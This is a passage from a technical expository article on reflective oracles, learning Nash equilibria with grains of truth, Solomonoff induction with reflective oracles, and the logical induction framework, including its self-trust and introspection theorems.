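The players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows the rules for the queries they make. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who care only about choosing the same side of the road will both drive on the left with some reflective oracles and both drive on the right with others. With still others, they choose at random and sometimes end up on different sides.

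In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents defect even against exact copies of themselves, unlike FairBot.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents discussed so far know each other's programs. A Bayesian player who doesn't know them starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the others might use, and updates it while watching them play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game, such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, provided each player's prior gives a positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

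This condition is hard to meet because the other players' strategies are best responses to their own priors about this player. The class of strategies must therefore contain the best response to any prior over the class. Leike and colleagues give an example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One strategy in the class cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Each of the others does the same, except that it starts defecting at a fixed round t if the opponent hasn't defected by then. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

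Considering all computable strategies doesn't work either. Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal of prediction, combines the forecasts of all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. AIXI, an ideal agent designed by Marcus Hutter, uses these forecasts to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Neither is computable, so an AIXI that considers only computable environments can't consider the possibility that its opponent is another AIXI.

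Leike and colleagues solve this by fixing one reflective oracle and considering the class of all machines that can consult it. If a machine might run forever, the oracle's answers divide the missing probability between the possible outputs, so each machine gives a complete set of forecasts. A machine with the oracle can calculate a weighted mixture of all these forecasts, so the mixture is also in the class. A machine can also find the best response to the mixture by using oracle queries to compare actions, as in matching pennies, so the best response is in the class too. A player whose prior covers the class therefore gives positive probability to opponents who reason in the same way. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), restates the result for any prior that a program can approximate from below.

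### Learning to play an equilibrium

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in a game of matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which any departure from its current policy will probably lead to zero reward forever. With average rewards of 2/3 and 1/3, neither thinks the risk is worth taking, so neither finds out that its belief is false.

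Thompson sampling provides the missing exploration. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities set by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each player's strategy is within that margin of a best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit-computable. The result holds for every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the players don't need to know at first that other players exist.

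The 2016 paper stated that convergence follows immediately for known repeated games, Kalai and Lehrer's original subject. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, says that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove this. It supplies the missing part, a strategy in the class that, for each member of the class, gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that member gives it. The machine that produces this strategy has to divide by its own earlier probabilities, which it gets by asking the oracle about itself. If every player uses the strategy as a model of the others and best-responds to it, then from some time on, play is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

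In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round therefore end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response and so never needs to randomize. But that response may not be in the class, because finding it could require breaking an exact tie between two actions, and the players in the class break ties by consulting the oracle.

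Wyeth and colleagues also explain why two impossibility results don't apply. John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once. One condition is that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions that the random strategy takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class fails this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the t-th machine's action and takes the opposite one. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list of machines, so in some round it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

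Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young showed that players almost never learn to predict each other if a small random amount is added to each payoff. A rational player of matching pennies randomizes only when heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs, and arbitrary real-valued changes almost always break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can make the expected payoffs exactly equal by how it completes the forecasts of machines that never halt. The reply is logically sound, but it means the players randomize because the oracle has adjusted their beliefs to produce an exact tie, which is a strange explanation of why anyone would play an equilibrium.

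### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by considering every sequence of future actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which instead predicts its own behavior. It evaluates each action by predicting the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects to. Their convergence results assume that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers possible, but they didn't construct a class of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it holds for the machines that share a reflective oracle, whether the agent uses the oracle to model only itself or its environment too. Convergence to AIXI's behavior also requires a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any such class.

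*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to agents with beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. An agent's own actions can then be evidence about what others will do. This matters most when agents are similar. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with two copies needs that description only once, whereas a universe with two unrelated programs of that length needs about 2,000 bits. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, the universe with two copies starts with about 2^1000 times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated programs. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore leads the agents to expect similar agents to behave similarly.

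In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, such an agent can reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, so both get 2 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. It therefore cooperates. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects. They defect because they hold the other player's strategy fixed while comparing their own actions. The embedded agents use evidential decision theory, which also considers what an action is evidence of. Critics of evidential reasoning object that cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues answer that an agent which is part of the world should take into account the correlation between its choice and the copy's.

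The paper proves that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds best to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with the others'. It uses reflective oracles to construct a broad class of universes where this condition holds. However, a best response to an agent's own beliefs may not be a best response given how similar the agents really are. The paper defines a stricter notion, the embedded equilibrium, which requires the latter.

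### Learning only part of a pattern

Reflective oracles also improve prediction when no other agents are involved. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) starts from a problem with ordinary Solomonoff induction. No program can list exactly the computable forecasting methods, so Solomonoff's mixture covers a larger class, whose members programs can approximate from below, including some that lose probability by running forever. The mixture belongs to this class, but its forecasts are only limit-computable. A deterministic oracle that made them computable would also enlarge the class, and the best predictor for the larger class would not be computable, even with that oracle. The same problem arises in the hierarchy of theories T+1, T+2 and so on. With a reflective oracle, the predictor can belong to the class it predicts for, and machines in that class can compute its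 forecasts.

In some sequences, every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to do so. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that the probability it gives the correct even bits does not converge to 1. They also showed that a rescaled version, whose probabilities add up to 1, succeeds.

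To prove that the reflective predictor succeeds, Kusum compares it with a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits and applies the rule to the even ones. This hypothesis is in the class because machines can use the predictor's forecasts. The predictor therefore gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction, say 2^−20, of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The two agree on the odd bits, and the hypothesis gives each correct even bit probability 1, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits never falls below 2^−20. This means the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, and its probabilities for the correct even bits must approach 1.

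The same method works for rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". If the true probabilities stay within the ranges, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the ranges. Suppose K is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the ranges, and C is a constant that depends on the predictor. The expected number of forecasts that miss their range by more than ε is at most (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²). For K + C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,466.

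The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence of bits. If it keeps giving bits about a 70% chance of being 1, then in the long run about 70% of those bits are 1. To prove this, Kusum considers hypotheses that shift the predictor's forecasts slightly up or down. If the forecasts were persistently too low or too high in some range, one of these hypotheses would outperform the predictor without limit, which is impossible because the hypotheses are all in the class.

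Another theorem constructs an equally good predictor, up to a constant factor, whose forecasts contain enough information to recover every hypothesis in the class. The predictor stores this information in its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Any sequence begins with at most one of these histories, so the change affects at most one forecast in that sequence.

### Which oracle, and which questions

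All these results assume that the agents consult the same reflective oracle. Suppose one of the two drivers consults an oracle under which both would drive on the left, and the other consults one under which both would drive on the right. Each oracle correctly describes the players who consult it, but the drivers crash. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. The assumption is easiest to defend for a single agent that predicts itself. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

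The choice of oracle can also affect which probabilities the machines can calculate. If a machine never halts, an oracle may complete its forecasts arbitrarily, so one can encode any probability distribution there, including distributions that no program could approach even in the limit. So even though some reflective oracles are limit-computable, others may not be. Every computable distribution is available with every reflective oracle, but nobody knows whether any other distributions are.

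Limit-computability doesn't make an oracle usable by real agents either, because the search puts no bound on how long an agent would have to wait for answers good enough to act on.

The oracle answers questions about what machines output, not about whether arbitrary sentences are true. Consider a machine that looks for a counterexample to a conjecture about the natural numbers, outputs 1 if it finds one, and otherwise runs forever. If there is a counterexample, the oracle must answer 1 to the query with p = 1/2. If there isn't, the oracle may give either answer. So an answer of 0 would prove the conjecture, but an answer of 1 would not settle it, and a reflective oracle could always answer 1 to such queries. Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer set of queries solves this problem, because no method of deciding whether programs halt works with every reflective oracle. Christiano's function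 does give the conjecture a probability, but no program can compute that function.

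## Logical induction and sentences not yet proved

No program can compute Christiano's function, because the function obeys the ordinary laws of probability, which require logical omniscience. A reasoner who obeys these laws must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating any digits. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

The diagonal argument about Christiano's function shows that no program can meet this demand for arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* gives a different proof, which starts by supposing that a program could calculate, to any accuracy, probabilities that obey the usual laws and give every theorem of PA probability 1.

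1. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. For each one, choose either the sentence or its negation, so that all the choices so far have a positive probability of being true together.
2. Some choice always works, because the probabilities of the two options add up to the positive probability from the step before. The program can find one by calculating both more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0.
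3. The choices never contradict PA or each other, since a contradiction has probability 0.
4. So the program would produce a consistent theory that contains PA and settles every sentence. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as Rosser strengthened it, no program can do this.

An algorithm can approach such probabilities in the limit. For example, it can add each sentence in turn to PA unless the theory built so far refutes it, removing sentences if it later finds a refutation, and give probability 1 to every sentence in the final theory. This method yields only 0s and 1s, but averaging several such theories gives values in between. Because these functions are only limit-computable, they are almost useless in practice, according to the paper.

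### Earlier attempts

In 1964 Gaifman worked out what it means for probabilities over logical sentences to be coherent, and added the condition that the probability of "for every n, ψ(n)" must be the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)". This condition is too strong for arithmetic, although it sounds like a good rule for learning from examples. A coherent function that gives every theorem probability 1 also gives probability 0 to every false claim that a finite calculation can settle. Gaifman's condition extends this accuracy to sentences that put one "for every n" or "there is an n" in front of such a claim, then to sentences with two, and so on. The function therefore gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so it is as undefinable as the functions in Gaifman and Snir's framework. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* also shows that anyone who considers only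 models made up of the ordinary natural numbers has already accepted the condition.

Hutter and others proposed a distribution in 2013 that generalizes from examples in Gaifman's sense. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no algorithm can approach it, even in the limit. Demski's logical prior, from 2012, is defined by drawing sentences at random, favoring short ones, and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the resulting theory. An algorithm can approach this probability, but its estimates along the way are not guaranteed to be sensible.

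A reasoner could instead start with computable probabilities that obey the laws for "and", "or" and "not", and condition on each theorem when its proof arrives. Demski found that if the reasoner rules nothing out in advance, someone who controls the order of the proofs can make it keep changing its mind forever about any sentence it is unsure of.

1. There is a theorem B that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given A. Otherwise its probabilities given A would be above one half for every theorem and below one half for every refutable sentence, and no program can separate the two.
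2. Since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B". The manipulator shows the reasoner a proof of this implication.
3. Conditioning on it rules out the cases where A is true and B is false. This removes at least half of A's probability and none of its negation's, so the odds on A fall by at least half.

If A has probability 1/2, and B has probability 1/2 given A, then a proof of "A implies B" lowers A's probability to 1/3. Proofs of "not A implies B" raise it in the same way. By alternating between the two, the manipulator can push A's probability below 1% and then above 99%. Every proof is valid, but none has any bearing on A, because each B is a theorem whether or not A is true.

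### A market in sentences

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* ends with a call for a middle ground, in which a computable reasoner learns from logical relations without having to know every theorem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed one. Its reasoner may be incoherent on any given day, as long as nobody can make unlimited money from its mistakes.

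In logical induction, a deductive process outputs a growing list of theorems, for example all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters on day n. Each day, a market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%.

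A trader is a program that writes down a trading strategy on each day n, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The strategy is a formula for how many shares to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. The formula has to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a price can't cause a sudden jump in an order. Without this rule, a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one whenever it isn't, so it would trade at every price.

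Many sentences never get a proof or a refutation, so the value of a trader's shares can stay uncertain forever. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every plausible "world", meaning every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

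The lower limit excludes traders who keep raising their stakes, for example by buying 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000. Valuing shares in plausible worlds lets traders profit from inconsistent prices on sentences that may never be settled. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader has bought 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares, which the trader bought for $5, are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

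The simplest such trader compares a sentence with its negation. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day n, and let

d = 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(¬φ).

The trader buys d shares of each sentence, or sells them if d is negative. If the prices are 40 and 30 cents, d is 0.3, and the trader pays 0.3 × 70 = 21 cents. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth 30 cents in total and the trader gains 9 cents. If the prices add up to $1.20, it sells 0.2 shares of each, receives 24 cents and owes 20 cents. The trader always gains d² dollars, so it never loses, and it doesn't need to know what φ means or whether it is true. If the sum of the prices differed from $1 by at least 10 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would gain at least a cent on each of those days and exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the sum of the two prices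 approaches $1.

De Finetti and Ramsey defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money for certain. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't could assemble such bets, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting the bookmaker's computing time and allowing the reasoner to lose a finite amount.

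### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm can easily defend against a single trader, because it can read the trader's strategy before choosing the day's prices. Given any set of prices, it raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping the result between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't profit in any world. For example, if the only trader were the one that compares φ with ¬φ, the adjustment would leave their prices unchanged exactly when they add up to $1.

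The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers. The algorithm therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

The algorithm defends against all traders at once by combining them into one. It can list every efficient trader by listing all pairs of a program and a time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. One trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains, so the algorithm gives the traders budgets. If a trader has a budget of b dollars, the algorithm scales down its orders whenever they could take its losses beyond b in a plausible world. The budget has no effect on a trader whose losses would stay below b anyway.

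The combined trader includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so all the copies together can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. Trader k joins on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. The combined trader would too, because it gets a fixed fraction of that copy's gain and loses at most $2 on the others. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

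The reflective oracle and Christiano's function also come from fixed points, but their fixed points cover infinitely many machines or sentences at once. Each day, a logical inductor needs only an approximate fixed point for the finitely many sentences being traded, so a program can find it.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, each by describing a trader that would exploit any market without that property.

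The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, never holding more than one. Its profit would grow without limit while its risk stayed bounded, which a logical inductor does not allow. Prices converge for every computable order in which the theorems might arrive, so Demski's manipulation fails. The limiting prices are also coherent: every theorem gets probability 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. No program can compute these limits, but the inductor's prices approach them.

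Convergence alone is easy to achieve, for instance by pricing every sentence at $0 until its proof appears. A logical inductor can also price theorems highly before they are proved. Suppose a program takes ten times as long on each input as on the one before, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though PA can't prove that it does so on every input. Let φₙ be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". PA can prove each φₙ by running the program, but if φ₁ takes a day, φ₂₀ takes 10^19 days. The sentences themselves are easy to write down, and for any list of theorems that can be generated efficiently, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. If these prices kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and start again.

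Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the program that generates the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it. The inductor doesn't need Hardy's understanding of the symbols. It would work just as well if the theorem prover replaced the basic sentences with numbers and output only facts such as "92305 or 19666 is true".

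The inductor can learn relations between sentences before it learns which of them are true. In the example, for large enough n, the prices of "the program outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" add up to nearly $1 by day n. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the prices in each group eventually add up to nearly $3.

Let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of π in decimal place 10ⁿ is a 7". These sentences are easy to write down, but nobody knows a way to settle φₙ without work that grows about as fast as 10ⁿ. Assume, as seems plausible, that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept falling below 8 cents, a trader could buy on those days, and about a tenth of its shares would eventually pay $1, for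 an average profit of at least 2 cents a share. Much later, when the deductive process has calculated the digit, the price of φₙ moves to $0 or $1.

One might also want the inductor to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the sentences it prices at 80 cents are true. This holds whenever the proportion of true sentences among them converges, but sometimes the proportion keeps fluctuating. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit decides whether all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But after a true cluster of 1,000, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next 10,000 are false, the proportion falls to about 10%. In this case the criterion guarantees only that the average price and the proportion of true sentences come arbitrarily close to each other infinitely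 often.

Finally, if PA neither proves nor refutes φ, the limiting price of φ is strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose it were 0. A trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls to 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total but would own more and more shares. Since PA doesn't refute φ, some plausible world always makes φ true, and in that world the trader's wealth grows without limit. The trader never collects these gains, because φ is never proved, but they still count as exploitation. The limiting price is also at least C × 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out φ, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ.

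The inductor can't also satisfy Gaifman's condition. It becomes certain of each sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", but its price for "PA is consistent" stays below $1 because PA can't prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this, since no method that an algorithm can approximate is both coherent in the limit and certain of every generalization whose instances it has all confirmed.

Levine suggests using a logical inductor to predict what an opponent's program will do. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates and either finds one or doesn't, whereas an inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search was still running.

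### What an inductor guarantees by a given day

The algorithm takes far too much computation to use in practice. To test one candidate list of prices, it checks every assignment of truth values to the sentences traded that day. For 100 unrelated sentences, that is about 10^30 assignments, and it may have to test an enormous number of lists. It also doesn't choose which sentences are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, which can't be run either but inspired practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors.

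The inductor uses far more time than the traders, but running long computations can't fully explain how it predicts their results. The time it needs for day n is fixed once we choose the deductive process and the list of traders. We can then pick a program whose running time grows even faster, and the inductor still learns the pattern in the program's outputs before it could have run the program.

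A more serious objection is that all the guarantees concern the long run. If we take any logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to $0, the result is still a logical inductor, because any given trader can gain only a finite amount from one bad day. The same is true of the first million days. The criterion therefore does not constrain the probability of any particular sentence on any particular day. Before the inductor has learned how "and" works for φ and ψ, it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would then give a probability of 1,200% for φ given ψ.

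We also can't calculate, in general, how long to wait for the inductor's price for a theorem to get close to $1. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence φ and every margin, a deadline after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. We could then search for a proof of φ while checking whether its price is ever outside a margin after that margin's deadline. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the check eventually succeeds for some small margin. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, and we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do.

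The specific algorithm limits each trader's gains, but only very loosely. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other copies lose at most $2, so trader number k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 100th trader with a budget of $1, that is about 8 × 10^30 dollars. If this were the trader that compares φ with ¬φ, the bound would allow the sum of the two prices to differ from $1 by 10 cents every day for about 8 × 10^32 days. The prices may well improve much sooner, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

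Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, uses the idea of limited traders to score a reasoner at a single moment on a finite set of claims. Each trader may combine only a few logically related claims, such as a claim and its negation. The score is the largest profit per dollar staked that such a trader can guarantee, counting each share as a stake of $1. If the reasoner prices φ at 40 cents and ¬φ at 30 cents, the score is 0.15, because half a share of each costs 35 cents in total and pays 50. For a fixed limit on the number of claims in a bet, a computer can calculate the score efficiently. By contrast, checking that a whole set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which means that no efficient method is known, and finding one would also solve a large class of other hard problems efficiently.

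Dragonevskiy tested language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the questions all had the same format, the models' probabilities were close to coherent, but traders could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 by betting on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats. Training a model against such traders reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold. In half the runs, however, the model did this by giving uninformative answers, until Dragonevskiy also rewarded it for accurate probabilities. At 7 billion parameters, some of the apparent coherence came from near-total confidence on most questions. A reasoner that gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1 can be perfectly coherent and often wrong. Dragonevskiy's traders can't profit from such errors because they bet only on logical relations, whereas the traders in a logical inductor can also profit when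 the deductive process settles a sentence.

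## What a logical inductor believes about its own beliefs

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so statements about them are sentences of arithmetic, which traders can bet on like any others. Once the deductive process has run the program for day n, it can prove what each price was that day, and traders can collect on their bets. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to work out what an inductor learns about its own current and future prices.

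### Today's prices

Let ψ be the sentence "φ costs more than 70 cents on day 50". The inductor may misprice ψ on day 50, even though it sets the price of φ itself, because it may not yet have learned how ψ relates to its own program. The introspection theorem concerns whole patterns of such sentences. Take any efficiently generated list φ₁, φ₂, … and two limits a and b, and let ψₙ be the sentence

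a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b.

Choose margins δₙ that shrink toward 0 by some efficient rule. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking toward 0, such that on every day n:

- If the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is outside the interval by at least δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.7, and φₙ costs 60 cents on day n, but ψₙ costs only 80 cents. A trader can buy a share of ψₙ, wait for the deductive process to calculate day n's prices, and collect $1. It doesn't have to run the inductor's slow algorithm, because its strategy is a formula that takes the day's prices as inputs. If such mistakes never stopped, the trader could exploit the market by repeatedly gaining 20 cents. The theorem needs margins because the trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. It buys nothing when φₙ's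 price is at the edge of the interval, and a full share only when the price is at least δₙ inside.

The probabilities that Christiano's function assigns to statements about its own probabilities are off by at most an infinitesimal, but no program can compute the function. A logical inductor can be computed, and its errors about its own beliefs are larger than infinitesimal but shrink as it runs.

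### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that PA proves equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < p. This makes χₙ true if the inductor assigns it a probability below p and false otherwise, so the inductor's probability is always on the wrong side of p, as any program's would be. However, the paradox resistance theorem shows that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p as n grows, so it ends up only slightly on the wrong side.

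Let p be 1/2. If χₙ costs 40 cents on day n, it is true, so anyone who buys a share gains 60 cents. If it costs 60 cents, it is false, so anyone who sells a share keeps the 60 cents. A trader who buys below 49 cents and sells above 51 gains more than 50 cents a share. If the price were outside this range on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. The same is true of any narrower range around 50 cents, so the price approaches 50 cents.

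Suppose a trader orders (0.5 − x)/0.01 shares at a price of x dollars, so it buys one share at 49 cents, does nothing at 50, and sells one share at 51. If nobody else trades, the market settles at exactly 50 cents. That is not below 1/2, so χₙ is false. A seller could try to profit by selling nothing at 49.9 cents, one share at 50 cents, and a proportional amount in between. The two orders cancel at about 49.91 cents, where the seller sells 0.09 shares. But this price is below 50 cents, so χₙ is true, and the seller has received about 4.5 cents and owes about 9. If a buyer then bets that χₙ is true, its orders can push the price up to 50 cents or more and make χₙ false again.

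So any efficient rule for guessing the side affects the orders that determine it. If some rule could pick out infinitely many days on which χₙ was true 60% of the time, a trader could buy at about 50 cents on those days and gain an average of 10 cents a share. A logical inductor rules this out. The fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ also comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often, though it may drift away in between. For p = 0.8, the price approaches 80 cents, and traders can do no better than to treat χₙ as 80% likely to be true.

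The inductor can't tell by introspection whether the price of χₙ is above or below 50 cents, because the price is too close to that threshold. If a price of 49.99 cents made the inductor nearly certain that the price was below 50 cents, it would also be nearly certain of χₙ, and the price would have to be nearly $1, which contradicts the price of 49.99 cents. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's price precisely, and χₙ moves to $0 or $1.

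The continuity rule excludes a trader who buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise, which would gain about 50 cents a day. One could object that the inductor escapes exploitation only because of this exclusion, but no market could protect itself from that trader by choosing better prices. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the inductor's success with paradoxes to the continuity rule, and suspect that other reasoners with limited computation could use the same method.

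### What it expects to believe later

We need expected values to state what the inductor expects of its later prices. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 defined by a formula, such as the output of a slow program. The inductor's expected value for X on day n, Eₙ(X), is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n". If the four prices on day 4 are $1, $0.80, $0.40 and $0.20, the expected value is 0.6. This average always lies between 0 and 1, even if the inductor has not yet learned that X has only one value.

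Now choose a later day f(n) for each n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. By the theorem on expected future expectations, for any efficiently generated list of such quantities X₁, X₂, …, the inductor's expected value for Xₙ on day n gets ever closer to the value it expects to give Xₙ on day f(n). If Xₙ is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes the theorem of no expected net update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n)),

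where ≈ means that the difference approaches 0 as n grows. For example, if φₙ costs 40 cents and the inductor expects it to cost either 10 or 90 cents later, it should give the higher price a probability of about 37.5%.

A trader can profit if the two sides differ. Suppose φₙ costs 40 cents, but the inductor expects it to cost 60 cents on day f(n). The trader buys a share of φₙ for 40 cents and sells a contract for 60 cents that will pay whatever φₙ costs on day f(n). On that day, the trader sells the share for the amount it owes on the contract, apart from a rounding error of at most 1/n, so it keeps about 20 cents whether the price has risen or fallen. The trader has to recognize day f(n) when it arrives, so the theorem requires that a program can calculate f(n) in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of f(n).

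A reasoner can agree on average with its later beliefs without trusting them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, describes a reasoner that gives φ probability 1/2 and is certain that it will later work out whether φ is true, then give φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability is still 1/2, so it satisfies the equation, but it has no reason to adopt its later opinion.

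### The self-trust theorem

The self-trust theorem excludes this case. Roughly, given that its later price for a sentence will exceed p, the inductor now prices that sentence at p or more. The exact version uses a weight, wₙ, that depends on what φₙ will cost on day f(n). The weight is 0 if the price is at most p, 1 if it is above p + δₙ, and rises steadily in between. Consider two contracts:

- Contract A pays wₙ dollars if φₙ is true, and otherwise nothing.
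- Contract B pays wₙ dollars whether or not φₙ is true.

According to the theorem, the price of A on day n is at least p times the price of B, up to an error that approaches 0. Dividing A's price by B's gives the rough version, but the theorem is stated without division because B's price may be 0.

Let p be 0.95, and suppose B costs 20 cents. A should then cost at least 19 cents. If it costs only 15, a trader can buy one A and sell 0.95 of a B for 19 cents, gaining 4 cents. If φₙ costs 95 cents or less on day f(n), neither contract pays. If the weight is 1, the trader owes 95 cents on B, but it can sell a share of φₙ for more than that. If φₙ is true, the dollar from A covers the share it sold. Weights between 0 and 1 work the same way with a fraction of a share. The trader keeps at least 4 cents in every case.

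So even if φₙ costs only 30 cents now, the inductor gives it a probability of at least about 95% conditional on its later price being clearly above 95 cents. The reasoner that expects to go insane fails this test because it would price A at 0 cents and B at 50 cents.

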